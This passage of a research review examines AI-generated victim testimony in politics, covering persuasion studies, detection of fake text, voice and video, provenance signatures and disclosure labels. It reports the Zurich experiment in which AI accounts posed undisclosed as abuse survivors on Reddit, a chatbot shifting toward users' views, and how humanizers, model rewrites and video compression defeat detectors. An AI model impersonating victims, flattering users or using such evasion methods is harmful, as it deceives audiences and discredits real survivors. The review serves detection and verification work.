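Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people discuss controversial topics with a chatbot or read a single statement written by a model. People's opinions hardly changed, while the chatbot shifted towards the views of the person it was talking to. Personal stories were associated with changes of position, but these were stories the participants told about themselves. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect of the chatbot's own arguments.

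*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the audience in the victim's place. Its system asks about a person's life and then helps them write a story in which a policy problem happens to them. In one experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In another, people wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily life. Other participants read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

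| Effect of writing one's own story on policy views | Compared with an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, 1,007 people | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security, 894 people | 0.54 | 0.67 |

In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer a new therapy had cured, much like the appeals charities use. People who wrote their own story ended up 0.16 standard deviations ahead of those who read about the girl, but only 0.10 ahead of those who wrote about celebrities. This implies that the girl's story did no better than an unrelated task, at least on average and within the margin of error. Stories about a single sympathetic child have failed to change people's views in other cases too.

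According to Ashkinaze and colleagues, the system worked mainly by making the problem feel close to the person's own life, and absorption in the story added little. They did not control how close people felt, so they cannot be sure of this. The finding suggests that campaigns that want the force of testimony without a fake witness could ask voters to imagine the policy in their own lives. However, this takes about six minutes of writing, which few voters will volunteer to do.

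None of these experiments, and apparently no published trial, compares synthetic victim testimony with a real victim's own account. Such a trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could film a survivor and then make three other versions: a clone of the survivor's face and voice speaking the same words, an invented victim describing the same events, and a narrator giving a plain account. They would show each version to a random group. They would need the survivor's informed consent, and they would have to let some participants believe that an invented victim was real until the study ended. Ethics committees may be reluctant to allow that after what happened on Reddit.

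### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The only known large test in which AI posed as victims was run on people who did not know they were in it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. The forum's rules require people to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not.

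The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. According to the moderators, the AI's personas included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor who worked with abuse victims and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said that they had checked each comment by hand before posting it and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

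The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of comment, which the researchers assigned at random. For generic comments, the model was given only the post. For personalised comments, a second model first inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. Personalised comments won a delta about 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and those from the specially trained model 9 percent. The researchers put the rate for human commenters at about 3 percent, so the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often.

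The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit's chief legal officer said the company would take legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish the full paper. The claim therefore rests on a short draft that no journal has reviewed, and other scientists cannot check the data.

Even if every number in the draft is right, the study cannot show how much claiming to be a victim adds to a comment's persuasiveness. The researchers randomised how much the model knew about the poster, but not whether it claimed to have suffered. The model made such claims when they suited the argument, so a comment in which a "survivor" argues about rape law differs from other comments in its topic, poster and reasoning as well as its speaker. To isolate the effect of the claim, the researchers would have had to write two versions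 of the same comment, one that began with an account of the speaker's assault and one that did not, and randomly choose which to post.

The comparison with human commenters is also flawed because nobody randomly assigned people and AI accounts to posts. A researcher checked every AI comment, while human commenters include people who write one careless line. Posters on this forum, unlike voters who see a campaign ad, have asked others to change their minds. The outcome measured, a delta, can also mean that a poster accepted only a small point.

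The experiment shows that a model can pose as a victim in front of thousands of people for months without the forum exposing it. Some of the people who replied had shared their own experiences of abuse with an account they took for a fellow survivor, and the harm to them did not depend on whether the comments persuaded anyone.

### What a voice or a face adds

Almost all of this evidence is about text. A cloned voice or generated face could make testimony more persuasive in at least two ways, by making the events more believable and by helping the audience empathize with the victim.

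The most useful comparison of video and text, *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021), did not use AI. In it, 7,609 Americans watched political clips drawn from a set of 72, read transcripts of them, or saw neither. People were more likely to believe that the events had happened when they watched the video than when they read the transcript. Video's advantage in changing their opinions was much smaller, and was similar to or less than the difference between reading a transcript and seeing nothing.

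Their result suggests that video mostly makes a message more believable. That could matter a great deal for invented testimony, which depends on the audience accepting that the witness was there, though it may not matter much for an ordinary argument, which viewers can weigh without believing the speaker. The filmed hardship story in the Colombian experiments also changed policy views more than the same words in text, at least at first.

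In *Deepfake False Memories* (2022), Gillian Murphy and Emma Flynn of University College Cork in Ireland gave 682 people false news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video. Some people "remembered" events that had never happened, but the deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories than text alone. This result is a reason for caution about claims that deepfake video persuades people more than text does. It does not rule out such an effect, because the study measured memory rather than political opinion and deepfakes were cruder in 2022 than they are now.

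How much a voice clone adds also depends on the audience. A congressional aide who had never heard Uzi Garcia speak could hear only a child's voice, which an actor or an invented voice could supply. A recognisable voice matters most when the audience already knows the victim from the news, or when the speaker is famous. For everyone else, the useful part of a clone is the claim that the voice belongs to a real person, which the campaign could also make in a caption.

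### An estimate for one testimonial

How much might one AI testimonial change people's views? The estimate below is for a single testimonial of about a minute, shown once to people who watch it to the end and believe it, on one policy, compared with no message. It uses points on the 0 to 100 support scale and rests on these assumptions:

- In the middle case, a victim's story persuades as well as an ordinary AI-written message. The starting value is 6.5 points, halfway between the two static messages that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Their storytelling result supports the assumption, since stories did as well as the basic instruction.
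- In the low case, the testimonial does as well as the hardship story in Colombia, which moved policy views by 0.07 standard deviations. If support ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, that makes 1.8 points.
- In the high case, being a story adds 0.14 standard deviations, the advantage that Oschatz and Marker found over messages without one, mostly about health. A voice and face add another 0.13, the gap between the filmed and written hardship stories.
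- Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect survives for a month, as it did after conversations with GPT-4o.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI-written message | 1.8 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Added because it is a story | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Added by a voice and face | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Effect straight after viewing | 1.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Share left after a month | 36% | 39% | 42% |
| Effect after a month | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

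If support for the policy starts at 50 percent, in the middle case it would rise to about 60 percent immediately after viewing and fall to about 54 percent a month later. In the low case the figures are 53 and 51 percent, and in the high case they are 71 and 59 percent. The human-made campaign videos in Chen and colleagues' comparison gained 5.9 and 13.5 supporters per hundred viewers, so the middle case is in the range of ordinary political ads shown to paid study participants.

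The table leaves out any extra effect from the claim that the speaker is a victim, because no experiment has measured one. The effect could be positive if audiences treat a victim's word as evidence, or negative if they look for fault in her or suspect a fake. Either would shift the table's whole range.

The estimate is also smaller outside a survey. If only one in four people who receive the ad watch it properly, which is another guess, the middle case falls to 1.6 points across everyone who received it and to about 0.6 after a month. Views on a single policy are also easier to change than votes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential election in 59 experiments with 34,000 people and found small effects on how people rated the candidates and planned to vote, regardless of the ad's sponsor or audience. A campaign that hopes to win an election with one invented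 victim is probably overestimating her effect, unless the race is very close or the press gives her story free coverage, as it did with Nayirah's.

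## Whether fake testimony can be detected

An invented victim gains most when the press covers her story for free, so it matters whether reporters can tell that she is fake. In October 2025, while a US government shutdown threatened food stamp payments, videos spread online in which AI-generated people posed as recipients, complained, and threatened to "ransack" grocery stores. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries' Complaints* describes how Fox News Digital reported the videos as real on October 31, then rewrote the story and acknowledged the error. According to KFF, a health policy research group, such videos drew millions of views within days, and Fox corrected its story after online commenters pointed out that they were fake. Many of the videos had signs that they were fake, such as sound that was out of sync with the picture.

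### Three questions, one of them for a detector

A detector can show, at best, whether AI made or altered a file. Anyone judging a victim's testimony also needs to know whether the events happened and whether the person agreed to the testimony. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes where an item came from, from verification, which establishes whether it shows what it is claimed to show. A genuine photograph can have a false caption, for example. Examining the file cannot establish whether the person consented.

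An AI detector would not have flagged the footage of Nayirah, because a real girl gave false testimony in a real hearing room. It should have flagged The Shotline's calls, although the deaths they described were real and the families had approved every script. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, AI wrote the stories, but the quotations in them came from real community members. When the researchers revealed AI's involvement, one participant replied, "I thought they were real people not made up stories."

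When a survivor uses AI to help write her testimony, a detector can correctly identify the AI use, but that does not show whether her account is true. Even light editing can set off a text detector. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that detectors classified 46 percent of human-written samples as AI-generated after one of Meta's older models had polished them, and 23 percent after the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had.

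Human editing can also change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers with their professionally edited versions. The same edits made some detectors more likely to flag a text as AI-generated and others less likely. Across 13 detectors, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0 to 100 percent. These were academic manuscripts, but a refugee whose statement was edited by a charity is in much the same position.

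### Written testimony

Most text detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing to score new passages. Some, such as GPTZero, also use a language model's probabilities to measure how predictable each word is and how much that predictability varies, because models tend to use more predictable words than people do.

The best commercial detectors do well on ordinary prose. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them on 495 human passages that predate ChatGPT and on passages by three leading AI models. The models wrote some passages from a short, plain instruction and others in imitation of a particular author, after reading five samples of that author's work.

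| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | AI imitation of an author missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

Scientific writing accounts for most of the misses in the last column. A victim's story is closer to fiction or a blog post, and the detectors missed only 1 to 5 percent of the imitated fiction and 4 to 19 percent of the imitated blogs. But Originality.ai also flagged 10 percent of the human fiction, so it might flag a true story told in a literary style.

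Every passage was about 500 words long, whereas a thirty-second ad script has about 75. Short passages are harder to classify because they give a detector less to analyse, according to Chicago Booth's description of a 2025 study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas. The Decoder reports that in the study GPTZero and Originality.ai struggled with very short samples, while Pangram's error rates on short texts generally stayed below 1 percent. An open-source detector in the same study misclassified up to 78 percent of human texts, according to BFI's research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

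Rewriting is a bigger problem than length. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models reduce human-written scientific abstracts to key points and expand those points into new text, then ran the results through the version of Pangram that Epoch AI had tested. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download. A campaign that gives a model the transcript of a survivor's interview and asks for a speech does something similar, though Epoch AI's results suggest that scientific text is an especially hard case.

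Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to test how well they handle new models. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models caught more than 99 percent of one model's rewrites but 3.8 percent of its successor's. The sharp drops in detection coincided with the largest changes in the models' vocabulary. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged one in eight human-written abstracts.

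Commercial "humanizer" services reword AI text to help it evade detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96 percent of AI-written abstracts after one such service had reworded them. Language also affects accuracy. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text was rare or absent, but caught only 71 percent of the AI-written texts in a set of non-English samples.

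Human readers are less reliable, and it is unclear how much experience helps. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these people detect AI text accurately. In its test on short stories, readers, including one expert, caught an average of 69 percent of the AI-written ones. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that time spent using AI made almost no difference to detection, but training with immediate feedback improved it. Its participants expected AI to write like an official or a scientist and not to produce dialogue or storytelling. That assumption helps fake testimony pass as human, because testimony is an informal first-person story.

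### Voices and faces

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews experiments on how well people detect cloned voices. In most of them, accuracy was between 60 and 80 percent, where guessing would usually give 50. The lowest figure, 16 percent, was for recordings that mixed real and cloned speech. A campaign could make such a recording by inserting a few generated words into a victim's real interview.

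In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to scam calls voiced by humans or AI and correctly identified the speaker as human or AI 37.5 percent of the time. There were too few listeners for the exact figure to mean much. It is more informative that they relied on tone and emotion, which voice models increasingly reproduce. A listener who trusts a victim's testimony because the voice is sobbing is relying on the same cue.

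Fake video is no easier to detect. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI-generated ones. The participants judged 60 percent correctly. They recognised 79 percent of the AI clips animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those generated from a written description. They also mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI-generated ones. The clips showed historical footage, film scenes and landscapes, so accuracy might differ for videos of a person speaking to a camera.

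Detection software looks for traces that a generator leaves in the picture or sound. Researchers often report its performance as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing gives 50 percent. Laboratory scores can be high, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost about half their AUC. A detector that scored close to 100 percent in the laboratory would be close to guessing after such a drop. No commercial system in that test reached 90 percent accuracy.

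The most relevant test is *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which ran three commercial tools in September 2025 on videos from a collection of 173, nearly all from social media and mostly about American politics. The tools were right 77, 75 and 45 percent of the time. About 82 percent of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been right more often than all three. On still images, the same tools were right 91, 89 and 84 percent of the time. Both the detectors and the generators have changed since then.

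Compression is one reason for the poor results. Social media sites compress uploaded videos, which destroys fine detail that many detectors depend on. *SynthForensics* (2026) measured 15 detectors before and after heavy compression. On one set of videos their average AUC fell from 68 to 45 percent, and on two others it fell by 8 and 13 points.

Some detectors learn how one person's face looks and moves, then check whether a new video matches. *MOTIF* (2026) describes one whose AUC fell by 4.6 points when videos were compressed, compared with an average of 24.6 points for general detectors. This approach suits politicians, because there is plenty of real footage of them. It could also help expose an unauthorised reconstruction of a victim if the family has enough home video. It cannot help with an invented victim, because there is no real person to compare her with.

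General-purpose chatbots, the tools voters are most likely to have at hand, are poor at detecting fakes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes including images they had made themselves. They still failed on images in a later test, after a California law began requiring companies to offer detection tools.

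### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a pattern that an AI generator hides in its output, for example as tiny changes to pixels, and that a matching program can find. In July 2026, a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread widely. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that detection tools caught it because it carried an invisible watermark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, explains that such marks survive most processing because they are part of the image.

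Under C2PA, the leading standard for signed provenance data, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made the file, including any use of AI, and signs the record cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. Leica began selling the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record is evidence when present, but screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it. A missing record therefore does not show whether a file was made with AI.

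Watermarks and signed records both depend on the maker's cooperation. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer can leave them out, so their absence does not show that a testimonial is real. For the same reason, neither method has a single error rate like a classifier's. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that signed records would deter cheating only if people treated a missing record as suspicious, which would require nearly all genuine material to carry one. Otherwise, people would also doubt a survivor who filmed her injuries on an old phone that could not sign the video.

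A valid signature also does not prove that testimony is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity, although some of its advocates have suggested otherwise. If a campaign films an actress describing an assault that never happened, a camera that supports C2PA will still sign the footage correctly.

### When most of the flagged accounts are true

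Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag genuine testimony if fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom collects 1,000 victim testimonies during a campaign and 20 of them are fake. Its detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real accounts. It will flag 18 fakes and 49 of the 980 real accounts, so about 73 percent of the 67 flagged testimonies will be genuine.

The table shows how this share changes with the detector and the number of fakes. The third row uses Pangram's results on Muse-Glimmer's rewritten abstracts, rounded.

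| Fakes in 1,000 | Fakes caught | Real accounts wrongly flagged | Fakes flagged | Real accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | About 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.02% | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 5% |
| 500 | 90% | 5% | 450 | 25 | 5% |

The cautious detector in the third row wrongly flags almost nobody, but it misses 16 of the 20 fakes. The last row shows how much the results depend on the share of testimony that is fake, which nobody knows. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who defended The Shotline, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. The share among people who contact a newsroom as victims could be far lower, in which case a "fake" verdict from the same tool would be more likely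 to be wrong.

The result in the first row would be worse if some real survivors had polished their statements with AI. Suppose 200 of the 980 had done so, and the detector flagged 23 percent of those statements, as in the DeepSeek-V3 result. It would then flag 46 of them and 39 of the other 780, and 83 percent of all flagged accounts would be genuine.

False flags seriously harm survivors because they accuse them of inventing what happened to them. A score comes with no reasons that survivors could rebut, and many assaults leave no witness who could support them. Opponents of their cause have a motive to publish the score. Missed fakes also do harm, as the food stamp videos did to the people they caricatured. Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions decide what rate of false accusations they can tolerate, then compare detectors on that basis. For testimony the rate should be very low,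 and a newsroom should treat a flag as a reason to call the person who gave the testimony, not as a finding to print.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) covers personal essays, one of the tested genres closest to testimony. GPTZero rarely gave human-written essays a confident "AI" verdict, but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

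### When real accounts are called fake

Once audiences know that convincing fakes exist, people accused by a real victim can also dismiss true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026), Nate Persily of Stanford calls it a bigger worry than people falling for fakes.

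*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of a politician's scandal, and some then saw the politician make this false claim. The claim raised support more than an apology or silence did, either by making people unsure what was true or by rallying supporters against the other side. The effect appeared mainly, and perhaps only, when the scandal was reported in text. Video evidence was harder to deny, and a fact-check could remove the gain.

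The paper first appeared in 2024, before realistic AI video was widely available, so video may now be weaker protection against false claims of fakery. It also concerns politicians and their own scandals, and nobody appears to have tested whether a survivor loses support when the accused calls her testimony AI-generated. Since so much testimony is text, or speech with no footage of the event, the results are not very reassuring for survivors.

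Such denials do not always succeed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Ardol, a Sudanese politician, dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated. Most people who replied did not believe him. They thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local slang, and some told him he was not important enough for anyone to fake. The argument from jokes and slang weakens as the models improve.

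Calling testimony fake can also be useful even if it convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this argument about war crimes trials, where a state shown footage of mistreated detainees may call it fabricated. If a campaign forces a survivor to spend the last week of an election proving that she exists, it has already drawn attention away from her testimony.

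### Checking the account itself

Investigators usually expose invented people by checking facts about them. In 2025 Wired published a feature by Margaux Blanchard, a freelance writer who was probably AI-generated. According to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*, Wired grew suspicious when she could not supply enough information for its payment system. An editor then ran the story through two detection tools, and both rated it as likely human. The Mill notes that the people quoted in the feature had left no trace online. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* that both publications removed her work.

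Lead Stories used similar methods to fact-check a video in which a woman in Atlanta tells a reporter that she sells her food stamps. Using checks that anyone with a search engine could have made, Duke (2025), in *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, traced the video to a TikTok channel that acknowledges all its content is AI-generated. Duke also found that the video was missing from the website of the Atlanta station it seemed to come from.

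Corroboration means looking for evidence that does not depend on the witness, such as a police report, a court file, a hospital record or a neighbour who saw the ambulance. It tests whether the events happened, however the video was made. Corroboration can also expose a false account by a real person, as doctors at the hospital in Nayirah's story eventually did. But many real events, especially abuse at home, leave no records, so an uncorroborated story is not necessarily false.

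Contacting the witness is the only good way to check consent. A reporter can reach a living victim through a lawyer, a relative or a number the campaign did not supply, and ask whether she recorded the statement and approved its use. Follow-up questions also test the story, because a prepared script does not cover everything a real witness would know. If the victim is dead, relatives can confirm who wrote the words. A survivor who fears reprisals can prove her identity to a reporter without being named publicly.

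Platforms can see evidence that others can't, such as when an account opened, which devices use it and whether many other supposed victims posted from the same place. Reddit's filters caught some of the Zurich researchers' accounts. Companies that run AI models can also search their own records. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that this kind of tracing fails when people run open-source tools on their own machines.

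| Check | Voter | Newsroom | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find where the account first appeared | Yes, with a search | Yes | Yes, from upload records |
| Look for independent evidence | Only published reports | Yes, including records and interviews | Rarely, without outside fact-checkers |
| Contact the witness | No | Yes | Only through the account |
| Examine the poster's history | Public posts only | Public posts only | Yes, including devices and linked accounts |
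| Run a detector | Free tools, with caution | Several tools together | Yes, on the file as uploaded |

Before an election, the main limit on detection is time. A voter who sees a testimonial on the last weekend can search for the victim's name and the event, and can decline to share the video if nothing turns up. Platforms can act quickly on suspicious accounts but are poorly placed to judge whether a story is true. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users.

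Newsrooms can check the most, but slowly. Fox issued its correction quickly because the videos were crude and commenters recognized them as fake, whereas reporters took more than a year to establish who Nayirah was. A newsroom without its own specialists can get help analyzing the file from TrueMedia's *Tools*, a free Georgetown University service that combines several detectors with human review. The quickest way to check the story itself is to ask the campaign to put a reporter in touch with the victim or her family, in confidence if necessary. If the campaign refuses, the newsroom can report the refusal before polling day without claiming that the testimony is fake.

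## What a label does to the effect

Detectors aren't needed to identify a synthetic victim if the campaign discloses it. Many lawmakers and platforms have therefore settled on disclosure labels, which tell the audience that AI made or altered the content. How well a label protects people depends on how much it reduces the testimony's influence.

In theory, a label should weaken testimony more than it weakens an argument. Suppose an ad claims that speed cameras save lives and cites a study. Viewers who learn that a language model wrote the script can still judge the study. But if a widow in the ad describes how a speeding driver killed her husband, viewers believe her because they think she was there. A label revealing that she does not exist removes their only reason to think it happened.

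Experiments support the prediction about arguments fairly well. The results for stories, appeals and videos are more mixed. A label usually weakens their effect, but many people still rely on an account they know is fake.

### Labels on arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some people read that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest read nothing about the author.

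The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 1.7 points. About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so the small difference is not due to people ignoring the label. The one exception was older participants, whose support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human label.

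Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies, on which people's views move easily, to give any effect of the label the best chance of showing. But the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and the label called the model an expert. Both features may have protected the messages from a penalty. The researchers expect a larger penalty for personal, human-sounding appeals, a category that includes victim testimony.

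Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, tested more emotional messages on 480 smokers. ChatGPT wrote texts about lesser-known effects of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures, in either a sombre or a humorous tone. A notice in large bold type credited the texts to artificial intelligence or to a group of experts and creative writers. Smokers found the AI source less credible, but the label changed none of the other outcomes, including their sense of risk and intention to quit. The AI label did not weaken the sombre texts more than the humorous ones.

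Emotion alone may therefore not make a message vulnerable to a label. The claim that smoking can cause blindness rests on medical research, no matter who writes the message. The test of intentions was weak, however, because the messages had not clearly raised intentions to quit, so there was little effect for the label to reduce.

### Labels on appeals for help

Charity appeals are closer to victim testimony, and the label does more damage there. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave people fundraising letters written by AI, by humans, or by one and edited by the other. All the letters raised donations by similar amounts, but the gain disappeared when the researchers disclosed that AI was involved. Marquette Today's *How AI can help — and hurt — when people fundraise* (2024) describes the same pattern in medical crowdfunding, where chatbots made appeals more effective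 until donors learned that chatbots had been used.

In Niu and colleagues' experiment, the gain disappeared even when AI had only edited a letter written by a person. A survivor who uses AI to tidy her own statement, and says so, could therefore lose as much support as a campaign that generated its testimony entirely with AI.

Donors seem to react to the sender as well as the message. The three studies in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation* (Baek, Kim and Kim, 2024) found that disclosure made charity ads less credible, which lowered people's opinion of the ads and their willingness to donate. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), which reports four studies from Jinan University in China, attributes the negative effect to a suspicion that the charity is trying to manipulate people. Voters already expect campaigns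 to manipulate them, so a label might add little, or it might confirm their suspicion.

Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023), in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, tested images of children. People who knew that AI had generated a child's face felt less empathy, expected to feel less guilty and intended to donate less. The penalty shrank when the charity emphasised its ethical motives for using AI. In extraordinary circumstances, people found AI images acceptable, and the images were likely to do about as well as real ones. The Jinan studies found that the penalty was also smaller when the charity explained that AI saved money on publicity and administration, although how much this helped depended on the organisation's size.

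A refugee charity can truthfully explain that it used a generated face to protect a woman whose family is still in danger. A campaign that invented a victim because no real one fit its message has no comparable reason, but it could falsely give the same explanation, and viewers could not tell whether there was anyone to protect.

Real audiences have been less forgiving than these experiments suggest. *Artificial Authenticity*, a 2026 report from the University of East Anglia, examined 171 AI-generated images by 17 organisations, including Amnesty International and the World Health Organization, and more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. About a third of the images concerned poverty, often showing children, and nearly 70 percent were meant to look like photographs. Captions disclosed the use of AI for 85 percent of all the images, but the organisations still faced a backlash.

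Of the comments, 141 were about the ethics of AI or whether the images were authentic, 122 criticised the images' technical quality, and only 80 discussed the cause. Some people welcomed AI as a way to protect vulnerable people from exploitation, but donors often rejected the images because they wanted an authentic witness. When an organisation did not disclose its use of AI, commenters tried to work out whether the images were real instead of discussing its work.

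These figures cover only people who chose to comment, and someone annoyed by an AI image is more likely to comment than someone moved by it. They also do not measure whether donations fell. But they do show a drawback that a survey experiment would miss. Labelling an image can turn the discussion to the label, and a political opponent would gladly encourage that.

### Labels on stories

Stories are thought to persuade partly by absorbing people, so that they argue back less. An AI label can weaken this effect. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes an experiment in which Chu and Liu showed people stories by a human writer and by ChatGPT, sometimes with the wrong label, so that they could separate the effect of the label from the quality of the writing. Readers who believed that AI had written a story were less absorbed, argued with it more and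 were less likely to hold beliefs that matched it.

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI label weakens testimony more than argument. Baek and colleagues cite a study by Bakpayev and others in which people rated emotional ads lower if AI had made them, but did not mark down ads that appealed to reason. But when researchers put AI labels on statistical and narrative arguments about health, finance and politics, both kinds seemed less persuasive, mostly by similar amounts. This may be because a narrative argument can use somebody's experience as an example without readers having to trust a witness.

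Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024) measured empathy directly in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*. In four studies in June 2023, 985 people each wrote about an important experience in their own lives, then read two other personal stories, one by a human and one by ChatGPT. Some read a ChatGPT story that a program had picked from an existing collection because it resembled their own. For others, ChatGPT wrote a new story in response to theirs. In two of the studies, people were told who had written each story before they rated their empathy.

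| Average empathy for the narrator | Author hidden | Author revealed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT story from the collection | 3.83 | 3.61 |
| Human story in the same studies | 4.01 | 4.10 |
| ChatGPT story written in response to the reader | 4.30 | 4.02 |
| Human story in the same studies | 3.96 | 3.93 |

Telling readers that ChatGPT wrote a story lowered their empathy for it, by d = 0.27 for stories from the collection and d = 0.40 for stories written in response to a particular reader. But even when labelled, the stories written for a particular reader drew about as much empathy as a real person's. A campaign could therefore roughly offset the label's effect by tailoring an invented victim to each viewer.

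Shen and colleagues estimated the effect of revealing the author by comparing separate studies, which they admit makes the design less clean. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those available now. Empathy is also not the same as agreement with a policy. Still, the participants' comments suggest that a label might leave so much of the effect in place because readers can respond to a story without treating it as testimony. One said the story could not be genuine but that "as a work of fiction" it was possible to connect with the characters.

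### Warnings that people believe and still disregard

People who treated a known fake as worthless evidence would judge a matter as though they had never seen it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some people saw a deepfake and others saw an actor performing the same script. In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version with noise covering the incriminating words.

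Before watching the video, some participants read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake." Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated the person's guilt and explained their answer. The table gives the share who judged the person guilty because of what the video showed.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
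| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real actor | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
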